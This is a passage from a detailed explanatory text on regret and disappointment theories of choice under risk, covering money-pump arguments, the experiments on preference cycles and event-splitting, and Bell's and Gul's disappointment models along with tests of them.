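This arithmetic does not require any emotion. The signed square is the plain difference multiplied by its own size, so someone would make the same choices if large gaps attracted more of their attention. Salience theory, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer published in 2012, is based on this idea and assumes that people give extra weight to states in which the two payoffs stand out from each other. Herweg and Müller prove that salience theory is a special case of general regret theory. Choices that fit the formula are therefore evidence that people compare outcomes state by state, but much weaker evidence that they do so to avoid an emotion.

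### Whether it is rational to choose this way

Most alternatives to expected utility theory drop independence, the rule that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which of the two a person prefers. Regret theory drops transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Many economists and philosophers consider transitivity the hardest requirement of rational choice to give up.

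Loomes and Sugden defended their theory as an account of rational choice as well as actual behaviour. They argued in 1982 that if people feel regret, it is hard to see why consistently taking it into account would be irrational. On their reading, preferring A to B means preferring to choose A and reject B over choosing B and rejecting A. In state 1 of the cycle, gamble A always pays 0, but the person has missed 10 if they rejected B and 20 if they rejected C. The three preferences compare six different experiences, so they don't contradict one another.

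Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on regret. He argues that transitivity is required only in some cases, because the importance of a difference in utility need not be proportional to its size. The same kind of non-linearity produces the three-gamble cycle.

The standard reply is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what they could have kept for free. Suppose a person holds A. A trader offers to swap it for C, which they prefer to A, and then to swap C for B, which they prefer to C. Finally, the trader offers A back for B plus a payment of 2. The person should accept, because A with 2 taken off every outcome still beats B, by an average of 12. They end up with the gamble they started with and are 2 poorer.

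A person who knows all the offers in advance can avoid this loss. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a defence of expected utility theory, explains this by working backward from the last offer. At the third offer, the person would pay to get A back, so accepting the second offer leads to A minus 2. They prefer C to that, so they accept the first swap, refuse the second, and finish with C without paying anything.

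Philosophers have since designed pumps that also work on people who look ahead. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, modifies the trades so that the argument can rely on dominance, the principle of avoiding an option that is worse whatever happens. Another design repeats offers that the person has refused. It relies on people trusting themselves to choose sensibly later, even after a choice that was already irrational, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find that assumption implausible. They therefore propose using trades in which every choice that the reasoning recommends ends the series. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example called the Upfront Money Pump. With the gambles above, it works like this:

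1. The person holds A. The trader offers to end the trading at once if they pay 2 and keep A.
2. If they refuse, the trader offers to swap A for B and then stop.
3. If they refuse again, the trader offers to swap A for C. A person who refuses this offer as well keeps A for free.

At the third offer, the person would take C, since they prefer C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave them with C, so they would take B, which they prefer to C. Refusing the first offer would then leave them with B, and they prefer A minus 2 to B. So they pay 2 at the start to keep A, which they could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson accepts that paying is sensible for someone with these preferences, and regards this as the evidence against the preferences.

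If the person decided in advance to refuse all three offers, they would have to keep A at the third offer although they prefer C. If they do, they either act against that preference or no longer have it, and then the plan doesn't justify the cyclic preferences.

A better reply for regret theory is that ψ, as defined so far, covers choices between two options, and the trader offers more than two. Loomes and Sugden extended the theory to larger sets in 1987. They showed that, in the extended version, someone whose pairwise preferences form a cycle doesn't trade around it forever and can't be "money-pumped" into bankruptcy. In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (1993), Sugden lets the preference between two acts depend on which other acts are available. For two acts, his axioms resemble those from which Savage derived expected utility theory, but without transitivity. In *Regret Theory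 with General Choice Sets* (1994), Quiggin derives a form for larger sets from the requirement that nobody can manipulate the choice. In his version, adding an option that is worse than another in every state doesn't affect the choice, and people measure regret against the best outcome available in the state that occurs.

By that measure, the cycle disappears when all three gambles are available. The best outcome in every state is 20, and each gamble falls short of it by 0, 10 and 20 in some order. The squares of these shortfalls total 500 for each gamble, so the person has no reason to prefer one to another. A minus 2 has shortfalls of 2, 12 and 22, whose squares total 632. A person who counts every gamble still available would therefore refuse to pay at the first offer of the Upfront Money Pump.

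This reply assumes that someone can reasonably regret missing an option they would not have gone on to choose. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers a similar idea, that "A minus 2 when A was available for free" is a worse outcome than plain A minus 2. The book rejects it because if people could distinguish outcomes however they liked, any series of choices would count as consistent. It proposes treating two outcomes as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other, and argues that a rational person would be indifferent between these two.

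The worry about unlimited distinctions is reasonable, but regret theory limits which distinctions are allowed. For example, a regret-averse ψ rules out the reverse of the three-gamble cycle. The claim that a rational person would be indifferent also comes close to assuming what is in dispute, since regret theory starts from the idea that the same outcome can feel worse when something better was available. So the money pump is a strong argument against someone whose pairwise preferences stay fixed whatever else is available, but it seems much weaker against the extended theory. The drawback of the extension is that adding a third option can change a person's preference between the other two, even if they don't choose the third.

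Loomes and Sugden's defence of planning around regret requires only that the person will feel it, not that the feeling is justified. One could object that someone who takes a sensible gamble and loses has made no mistake, so they have no good reason to feel regret and shouldn't plan around it. The defence seems right as advice to someone who can't stop feeling regret, but it is less convincing when the chooser is acting for other people, who would be worse off so that the chooser could avoid regret.

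Regret theory is useful to decision analysts whether or not they consider regret rational. To advise someone, they need to know how much that person values different outcomes, which they usually infer from the person's choices. If regret influences those choices, it distorts the measured utilities. Bleichrodt and colleagues developed a way to measure u and f separately, so an analyst who considers regret irrational can remove its effect and base the advice on u alone.

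## Experiments on regret theory

Early tests supported regret theory's prediction of juxtaposition effects. Starmer and Sugden (1989) separated these effects from those of probabilities in an experiment on common-ratio problems, some with real gains and others with real losses. Changes in juxtaposition moved people's choices in the direction the theory predicts.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden also looked for preference cycles, in papers published in 1989 and 1991. They used sets of three gambles like the following, which come from a later rerun. One of 100 numbered tickets decides the outcome:

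- A pays £18 on tickets 1 to 30 and nothing on the rest.
- B pays £8 on tickets 1 to 60 and nothing on the rest.
- C pays £4 on every ticket.

People choose between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C. Regret aversion allows a cycle in only one direction: B over A, C over B, and A over C. Suppose that £4, £8 and £18 have utilities of 4, 7 and 12. The signed square then gives

A against B: 0.3 × 5² − 0.3 × 7² = −7.2

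B against C: 0.6 × 3² − 0.4 × 4² = −1

A against C: 0.3 × 8² − 0.7 × 4² = 8

The person makes the cautious choice twice, but then takes A over C because the gap of 8 on tickets 1 to 30 counts heavily. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, put the rate of cycles in the 1991 experiments at roughly 20%, with more cycles in this direction than in the other.

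### Splitting an event in two

Moving outcomes to different states often changes the number of columns in the display as well. The common-ratio choice between a 20% chance of 40 and a 25% chance of 30 shows why this matters. Here are three ways to display it, with one entry for each column:

| Display | Option | Outcome in each column |
|---|---|---|
| Apart | Risky | 40 (20%), 0 (25%), 0 (55%) |
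| | Safer | 0 (20%), 30 (25%), 0 (55%) |
| Apart, with a split | Risky | 40 (20%), 0 (20%), 0 (5%), 0 (55%) |
| | Safer | 0 (20%), 30 (20%), 30 (5%), 0 (55%) |
| Overlapping | Risky | 40 (20%), 0 (5%), 0 (75%) |
| | Safer | 30 (20%), 30 (5%), 0 (75%) |

With the signed square, the sum for the risky option is 95 in both "apart" displays and −25 in the overlapping one. If people switch to the safer option when the display changes from "apart" to "overlapping", the cause could be regret or an event-splitting effect, in which people give an outcome more weight because they see it twice, without comparing the two options. The overlapping display shows the 30 in two columns instead of one.

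The split display can distinguish the two explanations. Adding the split to the "apart" display leaves the juxtaposition unchanged, so any change in choice comes from event-splitting. Moving from the split display to the overlapping one changes the juxtaposition but keeps the 30 in two columns, so regret theory still predicts a switch, while event-splitting in the winning outcome does not.

Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects*, tested for the two effects independently and concluded that the apparent juxtaposition effects were largely event-splitting effects. This corrected a reading of the evidence that their own earlier work had supported. Humphrey (1995), in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?*, reached the same conclusion both when people had complete information and when they did not.

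The usual explanation comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's theory of choice, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. On the curve they estimated in 1992, a 25% chance has a weight of about 0.29, while separate chances of 20% and 5% have weights of about 0.26 and 0.13, for a total of 0.39. This explains the effect only if people weight each column before combining columns with the same outcome.

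Splitting the 30 also gives the risky option an extra column with a zero, and people may dislike seeing zeros. Humphrey (2001), in *Are Event-Splitting Effects Actually Boundary Effects?*, controlled for this and still found event-splitting effects, though not in every case. He concluded that the effects arise mainly because people like to see more positive outcomes, but that an aversion to zeros had probably contributed to the earlier results.

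### Rerunning the cycles

Event-splitting could explain the cycles too. In the original experiments, people saw the choice between A and B in three columns:

| | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | 0 | 0 |
| B | £8 | £8 | 0 |

The choice between B and C had only two:

| | Tickets 1–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|
| B | £8 | 0 |
| C | £4 | £4 |

B's £8 appears in two columns when B is compared with A, but in only one when B is compared with C. This makes B look better against A than against C, so people are more likely to choose B over A and C over B. A's zeros also fill two columns against B but only one against C. Both differences make the cycle that regret theory predicts more likely.

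The controlled version uses the same three columns in all three choices. In *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998), Starmer and Sugden compared the two versions and found that the cycles persisted under the control. With the gambles above and 90 people in each group, 12.2% of people in the original version cycled in the regret direction and 2.2% in the opposite direction. In the controlled version, the figures were 11.1% and 3.3%.

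The layout made more difference. David Harless reported in 1992 that evidence of regret disappeared when each gamble had its own strip, with dividing lines only where that gamble's payoff changed. Starmer and Sugden found that strips reduced cycles in the regret direction to about 9%. In similar sets where the smallest payoff was above zero, the rate fell from about 19.5% to about 9%. Strips make it harder to compare the gambles ticket by ticket, so they should reduce the cycles if such comparisons cause them.

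Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, noticed a weakness in this experiment. The choice between A and B looked identical in the original and controlled versions, yet the two groups answered it differently. The groups may therefore have had different attitudes to risk, which could have hidden an effect of event-splitting.

He had 80 people, mostly students at the University of Nottingham, answer all nine versions, which combined three sets of payoffs with three ways of splitting the events. Each person made 60 choices on a computer, and the experimenters played out one of these for real money. Between 7.5% and 17.5% of people cycled in the regret direction, depending on the version, and at most 2.5% cycled in the opposite direction. The difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine versions. Raising expected payoffs by 75% made little difference, and cycles remained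 common when people answered two of the sets a second time.

Event-splitting had an inconsistent effect. Only two of 21 comparisons between differently split versions of the same choice showed a significant effect in the predicted direction. In one set, controlling for splitting cut cycles from 17.5% to 7.5%, but the individual choices in that set showed no significant event-splitting effect that could explain the fall.

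Over all nine versions, Humphrey's counts add up to 90 cycles in the regret direction and 7 in the other. The standard preference model in machine learning can't explain such a lopsided result. Under its logistic formula, the odds that someone prefers A to B are exp(G_A − G_B). Multiplying the odds around a cycle gives

exp(G_A − G_B) × exp(G_B − G_C) × exp(G_C − G_A) = exp(0) = 1

If people make each choice independently, the two cycles are therefore equally likely, whatever the scores. The same holds for a group of people with different scores.

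Occasional mistakes by people with consistent preferences don't easily explain the 13 to one ratio of regret cycles to opposite cycles in Humphrey's data either. The most common answers were the cautious ones, B over A, C over B and C over A, and mistakenly choosing A over C turns these into a regret cycle. But if mistakes were equally likely in every choice, there would be only about two regret cycles for each opposite one. If people made mistakes only when choosing between B and C, the ratio would still be only about five to one.

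These cycles were systematic, but Humphrey doubted that anticipated regret caused them. In many of the choices, people would never learn what the rejected gamble would have paid, so they had little regret to anticipate. He thought a rule of thumb for comparing payoffs described the choices better, and that regret theory's formula might capture that rule.

### Measuring the regret function

These experiments gave everyone the same gambles and inferred regret aversion from their choices. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue instead measured each person's utility u and regret function f. In the published version of their study (2010), they tested 55 students in Barcelona. A computer offered pairs of gambles and adjusted one payoff until it found the value that made the student indifferent between the two.

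The first stage measures utility. The student compares these two gambles:

- €20 with a probability of 1/3, and €16 otherwise
- €x with a probability of 1/3, and €11 otherwise

On average, students were indifferent when x was €34.60. The advantage of €34.60 over €20 then balances the disadvantage of €11 against €16. The computer next replaced the €20 with the student's own answer and repeated the question. Since the €16 and €11 stayed the same, the new advantage must equal the old one. After five rounds, each student had a series of payoffs equally spaced in utility, which averaged €20, €34.60, €47.80, €62.10, €76.80 and €93.30. The steps are also nearly equal in money, so utility was close to linear.

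The second stage measures f by weighing one step of the ladder against a wider gap:

- the fourth step (€76.80 on average) with a probability of 3/4, and €20 otherwise
- the third step (€62.10 on average) with a probability of 3/4, and €z otherwise

The gap between the third and fourth steps is three times as likely to matter as the gap between €z and €20, so the gap between €z and €20 has to count three times as much to balance it. If f were linear, €z would be three steps above €20. The average answer was only 1.7 steps above €20, so a gap 1.7 times as wide as one step counted three times as much. A second measurement with different amounts gave a gap of 2 steps.

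The students' answers gave disproportionate weight to large gaps, as regret theory assumes. A curve fitted to the average answers had an exponent on the gap of 1.89 in one measurement and 1.73 in the other, compared with 2 for the signed square. The median student's exponent was about 1.5. Every gamble had two different payoffs, so event-splitting could not have produced the result.

Individual measurements were much less reliable. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.02, so someone with a steep regret function in one was hardly more likely than anyone else to have a steep one in the other. The average curve may be real, but the method provides little information about how regret-averse a particular person is.

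A larger problem is that prospect theory explains the same answers. If w is the weight a person gives to a 75% chance, indifference means that w × 1 = (1 − w) × 1.7, so w is about 0.63. When the probability was 25%, the balancing gap was about 0.55 steps, which gives a weight of about 0.35. So the students may have overweighted a small probability and underweighted a large one, as people usually do in studies of prospect theory, rather than given extra weight to large gaps.

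Bleichrodt and colleagues tried to separate the theories with a question in which both chances were 50%. Regret theory then predicts that €z is exactly one step above €20, while prospect theory predicts this only if people give a 50% chance a weight of one half. The answers were close to one step, on average €30.70 against €32.20 in one measurement and €25.90 against €26.70 in the other. But the researchers had excluded seven students whose answers departed too far from regret theory's prediction, and four more from one of the measurements. With all the students included, one of two statistical tests found a significant difference in that measurement (p = 0.04). This weakens the evidence for regret theory.

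In the 2007 version, Bleichrodt and colleagues reported a different curve from an experiment with 56 students in the final analysis and payoffs starting at €200. Large gaps again counted disproportionately, but for 41 of the 56 students the curve bent the other way at the low end. The researchers suggested that small amounts might not provoke regret. That seems doubtful, because the smallest gap in 2007 was typically €190, and the 2010 students gave disproportionate weight to gaps of a few tens of euros. The researchers also suggested that students started from a probability of 50% and adjusted too little, which seems more plausible. The researchers had asked students for probabilities in 2007, and they switched to asking for payoffs in 2010 partly because small errors in a probability can distort the curve.

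### Cycles made to measure

If the measured curve really reflects regret, it should predict who will cycle. Baillon and colleagues tested this with 54 students in Rotterdam. They first measured each student's ladder and regret function in much the same way, then used the student's own ladder to build 14 sets of three gambles. One set looked like this, with payoffs in steps above €20 and three equally likely states:

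| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each comparison sets one gap of two steps against two gaps of one step, as in the cycle with payoffs of 0, 10 and 20. Regret aversion therefore predicts A over B, B over C and C over A. Because each student had their own ladder, this prediction didn't depend on everyone valuing money alike.

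The measured curves were again convex on average, with a power of 1.67. This means a gap of two steps counts about 3.2 times as much as a gap of one step, so it outweighs two one-step gaps combined. The researchers also simulated students who followed regret theory but made errors. More than 25% of the simulated answers formed cycles under every setting they tried, and about half did under the more realistic settings.

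Real students cycled in 6% to 20% of cases, depending on the set. On average over the 14 sets, they cycled in the regret direction in about 4% of cases and in the opposite direction in 6%, so the asymmetry found in earlier experiments had disappeared. The measured convexity of a student's regret function did not help predict their individual choices. Among the students with the most clearly curved functions, it helped predict the direction of their cycles, but none of them cycled more than three times.

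Prospect theory did better. Baillon and colleagues used the same measurements to calculate each student's probability weights and found that the theory significantly predicted the choices, though it was clearly wrong about some of the sets. They also tested a model Loomes proposed in 2010, in which people give extra attention to the larger of two differences. People with a higher value of the model's main parameter cycled more often, but like regret theory, the model did not predict individual choices.

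Regret theory might still hold for two-payoff gambles, though it would be of limited use if it held only for those. The researchers measured regret with two-payoff gambles but tested the theory with three-payoff ones. The students may have handled the two kinds differently, because people tend to fall back on simple rules when a task gets harder.

It is harder to explain why Humphrey's students cycled consistently in one direction and Baillon and colleagues' students did not. Humphrey's gambles often included a zero or a certain payoff, while Baillon and colleagues avoided zeros and kept the number of columns constant. Certainty can't be the whole explanation, because Humphrey found the same asymmetry in a set of gambles without certain payoffs. Zeros may have mattered more, but none of these experiments varied only the zeros.

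### Salience and correlation

The attention-based salience theory revived interest in juxtaposition, which recent papers usually call correlation. Because salience theory is a special case of general regret theory, most experiments on correlation test both theories at once.

Its supporters often use another problem from Allais, in which both gambles share a likely outcome. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, in Israeli pounds, has two choices:

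- 2,400 for certain, or a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing
- a 34% chance of 2,400, or a 33% chance of 2,500

In one experiment, 82% of people took a certain 2,400 in the first choice and 83% took a chance of 2,500 in the second. This combination violates expected utility theory, because the second choice differs from the first only by removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options.

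With payoffs in hundreds, the signed square gives the riskier option in the first choice 0.33 × 1² − 0.01 × 24² = −5.4. In the second choice, if separate draws decide the two gambles, the riskier option's sum is about 5.0, so the person switches to it. If one draw decides both, so that 2,500 and 2,400 are paid in the same 33% of cases and 2,400 alone in a further 1%, the sum is −5.4 again and the person should stay with 2,400. Salience theory makes a similar prediction, and several experiments seemed to confirm it. But using one draw also splits the 2,400 into two columns, of 33% and 1%, while the 2,500 has only one, and event-splitting predicts the same change in choices.

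In *Salience or event-splitting?*, Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024) revisit this problem in the form used by three earlier salience studies, along with an experiment on Mao pairs, which are pairs of gambles with the same mean and variance but opposite skewness. In both settings, event-splitting accounted for most of the apparent effect of correlation. Once Loewenfeld and Zheng controlled for it, they found no consistent evidence that correlation mattered. Much the same had happened to the first juxtaposition experiments three decades earlier.

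Even with careful controls, experimenters usually have to redraw the display when they change the correlation. *Investigating the empirical validity of salience theory*, a registered plan for an experiment, describes a way to avoid this. It also includes a treatment in which event-splitting should push choices away from salience theory's prediction instead of towards it.

*Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026) used a choice task designed to sort people into three types of preference. In several experiments, choices overall responded to correlation, but in the opposite direction from what regret theory and salience theory predict. A minority of people drove this pattern. Such preferences would also reverse the direction of preference cycles. These reverse cycles were slightly more common in the data of Baillon and colleagues, but this is only suggestive because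 cycles in both directions were rare there.

The experiments give only weak support to regret theory's account of juxtaposition. Event-splitting explains most of the early shifts in choice between two gambles and most of the shifts in the salience studies. The one-way cycles in the older sets of three gambles persisted after controlling for event-splitting, but they did not appear in the sets designed to produce them.

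### When people expect to find out

Psychologists tested for regret more directly by changing what people would learn after choosing. Suppose someone must choose between a riskier and a safer gamble, and will learn the riskier gamble's result whichever they pick, but the safer gamble's result only if they pick it. If they pick the safer gamble, they may learn that the riskier one would have paid more. They avoid such a comparison by picking the riskier one, because they then never learn the safer gamble's result. Someone who wants to avoid regret should therefore lean towards the gamble whose result they will learn anyway.

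Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found in *Consequences of Regret Aversion* (1996) that people moved towards whichever gamble's result they expected to learn, whether it was the riskier or the safer one. Avoiding regret can therefore lead people to take more risk as well as less. Larrick and Boles had reported in 1995 that regret made people less averse to risk in a negotiation experiment.

Event-splitting can't explain a change caused by expected feedback, because the payoffs, the probabilities and the display can all stay the same. Salience theory can't explain it either, at least if the feedback doesn't draw attention to different payoffs. The feedback experiments are therefore better evidence for anticipated regret than the experiments on cycles. But they don't support the formula in the same way, because the function ψ has no term for whether the person will learn what the rejected option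 paid.

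## Disappointment theory and its tests

People can be disappointed by the option they chose even if they never learn what a rejected option would have paid. Bell published *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* in 1985, three years after his theory of regret. In it, he observes that winning $10,000 may make someone much happier if it is the top prize in a lottery than if it is the lowest. The 1988 version adds the example of an employee who receives a $5,000 bonus and will be delighted if they expected nothing but disappointed if they expected $10,000.

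Neither example involves a rejected option. Disappointment comes from comparing an outcome with what the same option led the person to expect, while regret comes from comparing it with what another option would have yielded. Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2000), in *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies*, illustrate the difference with two actions whose payoffs depend on five equally likely states:

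| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $250 | $100 | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| B | $0 | $250 | $100 | $100 | $50 |

Each action pays $100 on average. Someone who chooses A gets exactly this average in state 2, so they have no reason to be disappointed, but they may regret not choosing B, which would have paid $250. Someone who chooses B gets only $50 in state 5. That is disappointing, but they have nothing to regret, because A would have paid the same. (The luck that Knox and colleagues subtract from regret also compares a result with the average for the same action.)

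Loomes and Sugden (1986) independently developed a similar theory in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*. Both versions assume that people anticipate disappointment and its opposite, elation, and take these feelings into account when they choose.

### Expecting the average

In Bell's simplest version, people expect a gamble's average payoff, m. Disappointment is proportional to how far an outcome falls below m, and elation to how far it rises above m. If d is the weight of disappointment and e the weight of elation, then

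value = m + e × (average excess over m) − d × (average shortfall below m)

An outcome above m counts as a shortfall of zero, and an outcome below m as an excess of zero. The average excess over a mean always equals the average shortfall below it, so the formula reduces to

value = m − (d − e) × (average shortfall below m)

Someone who feels both emotions equally strongly therefore chooses by average payoff alone, just as someone with a linear regret function chooses by expected utility. Bell considers a person who holds an even chance of $0 or $2,000 and would rather have $950 for certain. The average payoff is $1,000 and the average shortfall is $500, so the person prefers the certain sum if d exceeds e by more than 0.1. Economists would usually attribute this preference to each extra dollar mattering less than the one before, whereas Bell attributes it to the certain sum carrying no risk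 of disappointment.

Loomes and Sugden measure the gap in utility and let the feeling grow out of proportion to it. Chauveau and Nalpas (2010), in *Disappointment Models*, write their formula as the average of

u(x) + D(u(x) − ū)

where ū is the gamble's expected utility and D turns the gap into elation or disappointment. Laciana and Weber (2008), in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, explain why the curve matters. A linear D can account for some common-ratio choices, in which people take a certain sum but switch to the riskier option once the chances of both shrink. It can't do so when the two options have the same average payoff.

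A person chooses first between 30 for certain and a 75% chance of 40, then between a 20% chance of 30 and a 15% chance of 40. Both options average 30 in the first choice and 6 in the second. If D is linear, the person prefers the option with the smaller average shortfall. The shortfalls for the 30 and the 40 are 0 and 7.5 in the first choice and 4.8 and 5.1 in the second, so the person takes the 30 both times. If D is the signed square and utility is linear, the average feelings are 0 and −150 in the first choice and 86 and 143 in the second. The person switches to the 40 in the second choice because squaring gives the large elation of an unlikely win more than proportional weight.

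Laciana and Weber compare each outcome with the best one the same option could have produced. Their explanation of Allais's problem then requires disappointment to grow at a decreasing rate as the gap widens, and regret to grow at an increasing rate. They knew of no data that could test this prediction. The right curve depends on what people compare the outcome with, and choices between gambles give evidence only about the combination of curve and comparison.

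### Expecting what the gamble is worth

Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, uses a different expectation. An outcome disappoints if it is worse than the gamble's certainty equivalent, the certain sum that the person considers exactly as good as the gamble. The theory has one more parameter than expected utility theory, a number β for how much extra weight disappointment gets. When utility is linear, the certainty equivalent v solves an equation that Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, put in this form:

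average excess over v = (1 + β) × (average shortfall below v)

For an even chance of 100 or 0, with β = 1, this becomes

0.5 × (100 − v) = 2 × 0.5 × v

50 − 0.5v = v

v = 33.3

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, give an equivalent calculation, which multiplies the probability of each disappointing outcome by 1 + β and then takes the weighted average. Here the 0 counts twice and the 100 once, so the gamble is worth a third of 100. Gambles with more outcomes are more difficult because v, the number the calculation is meant to find, determines which outcomes are disappointing.

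Gul's equation also rearranges to v = m − β × (average shortfall below v). This is Bell's formula, except that the shortfall is measured from v instead of the mean. With d − e = 1, Bell's formula values the same gamble at only 25. Gul's value is higher because the person in his theory expects less from the gamble, so getting nothing is less disappointing.

The theory reduces to expected utility when β is zero, and a negative β describes someone who seeks elation. With β = 1, the theory explains the original common-ratio pattern, because a certain 30 is worth more than an 80% chance of 40 (26.7), but a 20% chance of 40 (4.4) is worth more than a 25% chance of 30 (4.3).

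Gul's theory is less able to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. With β = 1 and linear utility, a person would pay almost 2 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 100, but only 0.5 for a 1% chance of winning 100, because the ticket is almost certain to disappoint. *A second-generation disappointment aversion theory of decision making under risk* adds a separate taste for gambling to explain such cases. The theory then fits more choices, but disappointment no longer explains why people buy the ticket.

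### Separating disappointment from regret

All these versions value an option using only its own outcomes and their probabilities. Actions A and B in the table above each offer a 20% chance of $250, a 40% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of nothing, so every version gives them the same value. Regret theory does not, because it compares the two actions state by state. With the signed square, A has an advantage of 250² in state 1 and disadvantages of 150² in state 2 and 100² in state 4, so the person chooses A.

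Bellini and colleagues restate Gul's theory in terms of states of the world, which lets them identify when two options disappoint in the same states. In this version, two options are still equally good if they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Disappointment theories therefore predict neither juxtaposition effects nor preference cycles.

An experimenter can test for regret by looking for juxtaposition effects. To test for disappointment, the experimenter can take a state in which both options yield the same outcome and replace that outcome with a different one, again the same for both. Regret theory ignores such a state, but the replacement changes what a person expects from each option.

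Kahneman and Tversky's version of Allais's problem illustrates this when a single draw decides both gambles. The second choice differs from the first only in removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, so under the signed square the person prefers the safer option as strongly as before. Under Gul's theory with β = 1, the riskier option in the first choice is worth 2,385, so the person takes the certain 2,400. In the second choice, a 33% chance of 2,500 is worth 494 and a 34% chance of 2,400 is worth 492. The person switches to the riskier option because getting nothing is much more disappointing when 2,400 was almost certain, as it was in the first choice.

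Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, ran an experiment designed to test for both effects and indicate which mattered more. They argued that most existing evidence came from experiments that were built around conventional theory and could not test the newer theories directly. Their experiment came six years before Starmer and Sugden's work on event-splitting, so any effect of rearranging outcomes needs the same caution as the other early evidence for regret. Thirteen years later, a review by Zeelenberg and colleagues still found "virtually no empirical research" on how disappointment affects decisions, though it listed ten studies in which anticipated regret had influenced people's choices.

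### Mixing two gambles

Gul's theory predicts a property that economists call betweenness, which the versions based on the average do not predict. If a person prefers one gamble to another, a random draw that decides which of the two they get should rank between them. If they are indifferent between the two gambles, they should also be indifferent between either one and the draw.

Suppose someone with β = 1 tosses a coin to decide whether they get a certain 33.3 or an even chance of 100 or 0. This mixture pays 100 with a probability of 25%, 33.3 with 50% and nothing with 25%. Gul's equation values it at 33.3, the same as both of its parts. Bell's formula also values the original gamble at 33.3 if d − e is two thirds, but it values the mixture at only 31.9, because the chance of 100 raises the average to 41.7 and makes receiving 33.3 a disappointment. Chauveau and Nalpas point out that models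 of Loomes and Sugden's kind can violate betweenness too. Evidence against betweenness therefore counts against Gul's theory in particular.

Drazen Prelec published a striking example in 1990, with these gambles:

- a 34% chance of $20,000
- a 17% chance of $30,000
- a 32% chance of $20,000 and a 1% chance of $30,000

Most people preferred the first gamble to the second, but the third to the first. Compared with the first gamble, the second lowers the chance of $20,000 by 34 percentage points and raises the chance of $30,000 by 17. The third lowers the chance of $20,000 by two points and raises the chance of $30,000 by one. The ratio is the same, so the third gamble is a mixture of the other two. Someone who obeys betweenness and prefers the first gamble to the second should also prefer the first to the third.

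Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho reviewed such experiments in 1994, added their own, and concluded that people systematically violate betweenness. Prospect theory explains Prelec's example easily, since people give a 1% chance too much weight and barely notice the difference between 34% and 33%. Gul's theory can't explain it with any β or utility function. *A second-generation disappointment aversion theory* allows violations of betweenness, which amounts to accepting that this part of Gul's theory describes people incorrectly.

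Fitting a theory to one person's choices may not be conclusive either. Carbone and Hey had forty people take part in two experiments within a week, ranking a whole set of gambles in one and choosing between pairs in the other. The same person apparently followed different theories in the two experiments. An estimate of someone's β may therefore reflect the task as much as their dislike of disappointment.

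### Working towards an expected payment

The best-known experiments on expectations measure how hard people work. In *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2011), by Johannes Abeler and colleagues, students earned 20 cents for each table in which they correctly counted the zeros, and could stop when they liked. They knew they had a 50% chance of receiving their earnings and would otherwise get a fixed payment of €3 in one group and €7 in the other.

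On the standard view, the size of the fixed payment shouldn't affect how long students work, because another table always brings a 50% chance of 20 cents more, which is worth 10 cents. If students dislike disappointment, however, another table is worth more than that while they have earned less than the fixed payment, because it narrows the gap between the two possible results. Once they have earned more, another table is worth less because it widens the gap. In Bell's formula with d − e = 1, the next table is worth 15 cents while earnings are below the fixed payment and 5 cents once they are above it. Students should therefore tend to stop when their earnings reach the fixed payment, and those with the higher fixed payment should work longer.

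Both things happened. Students stopped after earning about €7.40 on average when the fixed payment was €3, and about €9.20 when it was €7. In each group, the most common stopping point was exactly the fixed payment. The result does not favour one version of disappointment theory over another. It also fits the theory of Kőszegi and Rabin, in which people compare an outcome with every outcome they expected instead of with a single number. Some students may also have adopted €7 as a goal simply because it is a conspicuous figure.

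Camerer led a project that repeated eighteen economics experiments and reported the results in 2016. When the project repeated Abeler and colleagues' experiment with a larger sample, the effect went in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The project also repeated an experiment by Ericson and Fuster, in which people who expected to keep a mug became less willing to exchange it. The result of the repeat narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Uri Gneezy and colleagues varied the possible payments more widely in a task like Abeler's, and reported in 2017 that effort did not rise steadily with expectations, as the theory predicts it should. Expectations may well affect effort, but the effect appears to be smaller and less regular than Abeler and colleagues' 2011 experiment suggested.

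David Gill and Victoria Prowse tested for disappointment in a contest (*A Structural Analysis of Disappointment Aversion in a Real Effort Competition*, 2012). Two people competed for a prize by moving sliders on a screen to their midpoints. Each had two minutes, and the second person saw the first one's score before starting. Each additional slider raised a person's chance of winning by one percentage point, whatever the rival's score, so someone who cared only about money had no reason to respond to that score.

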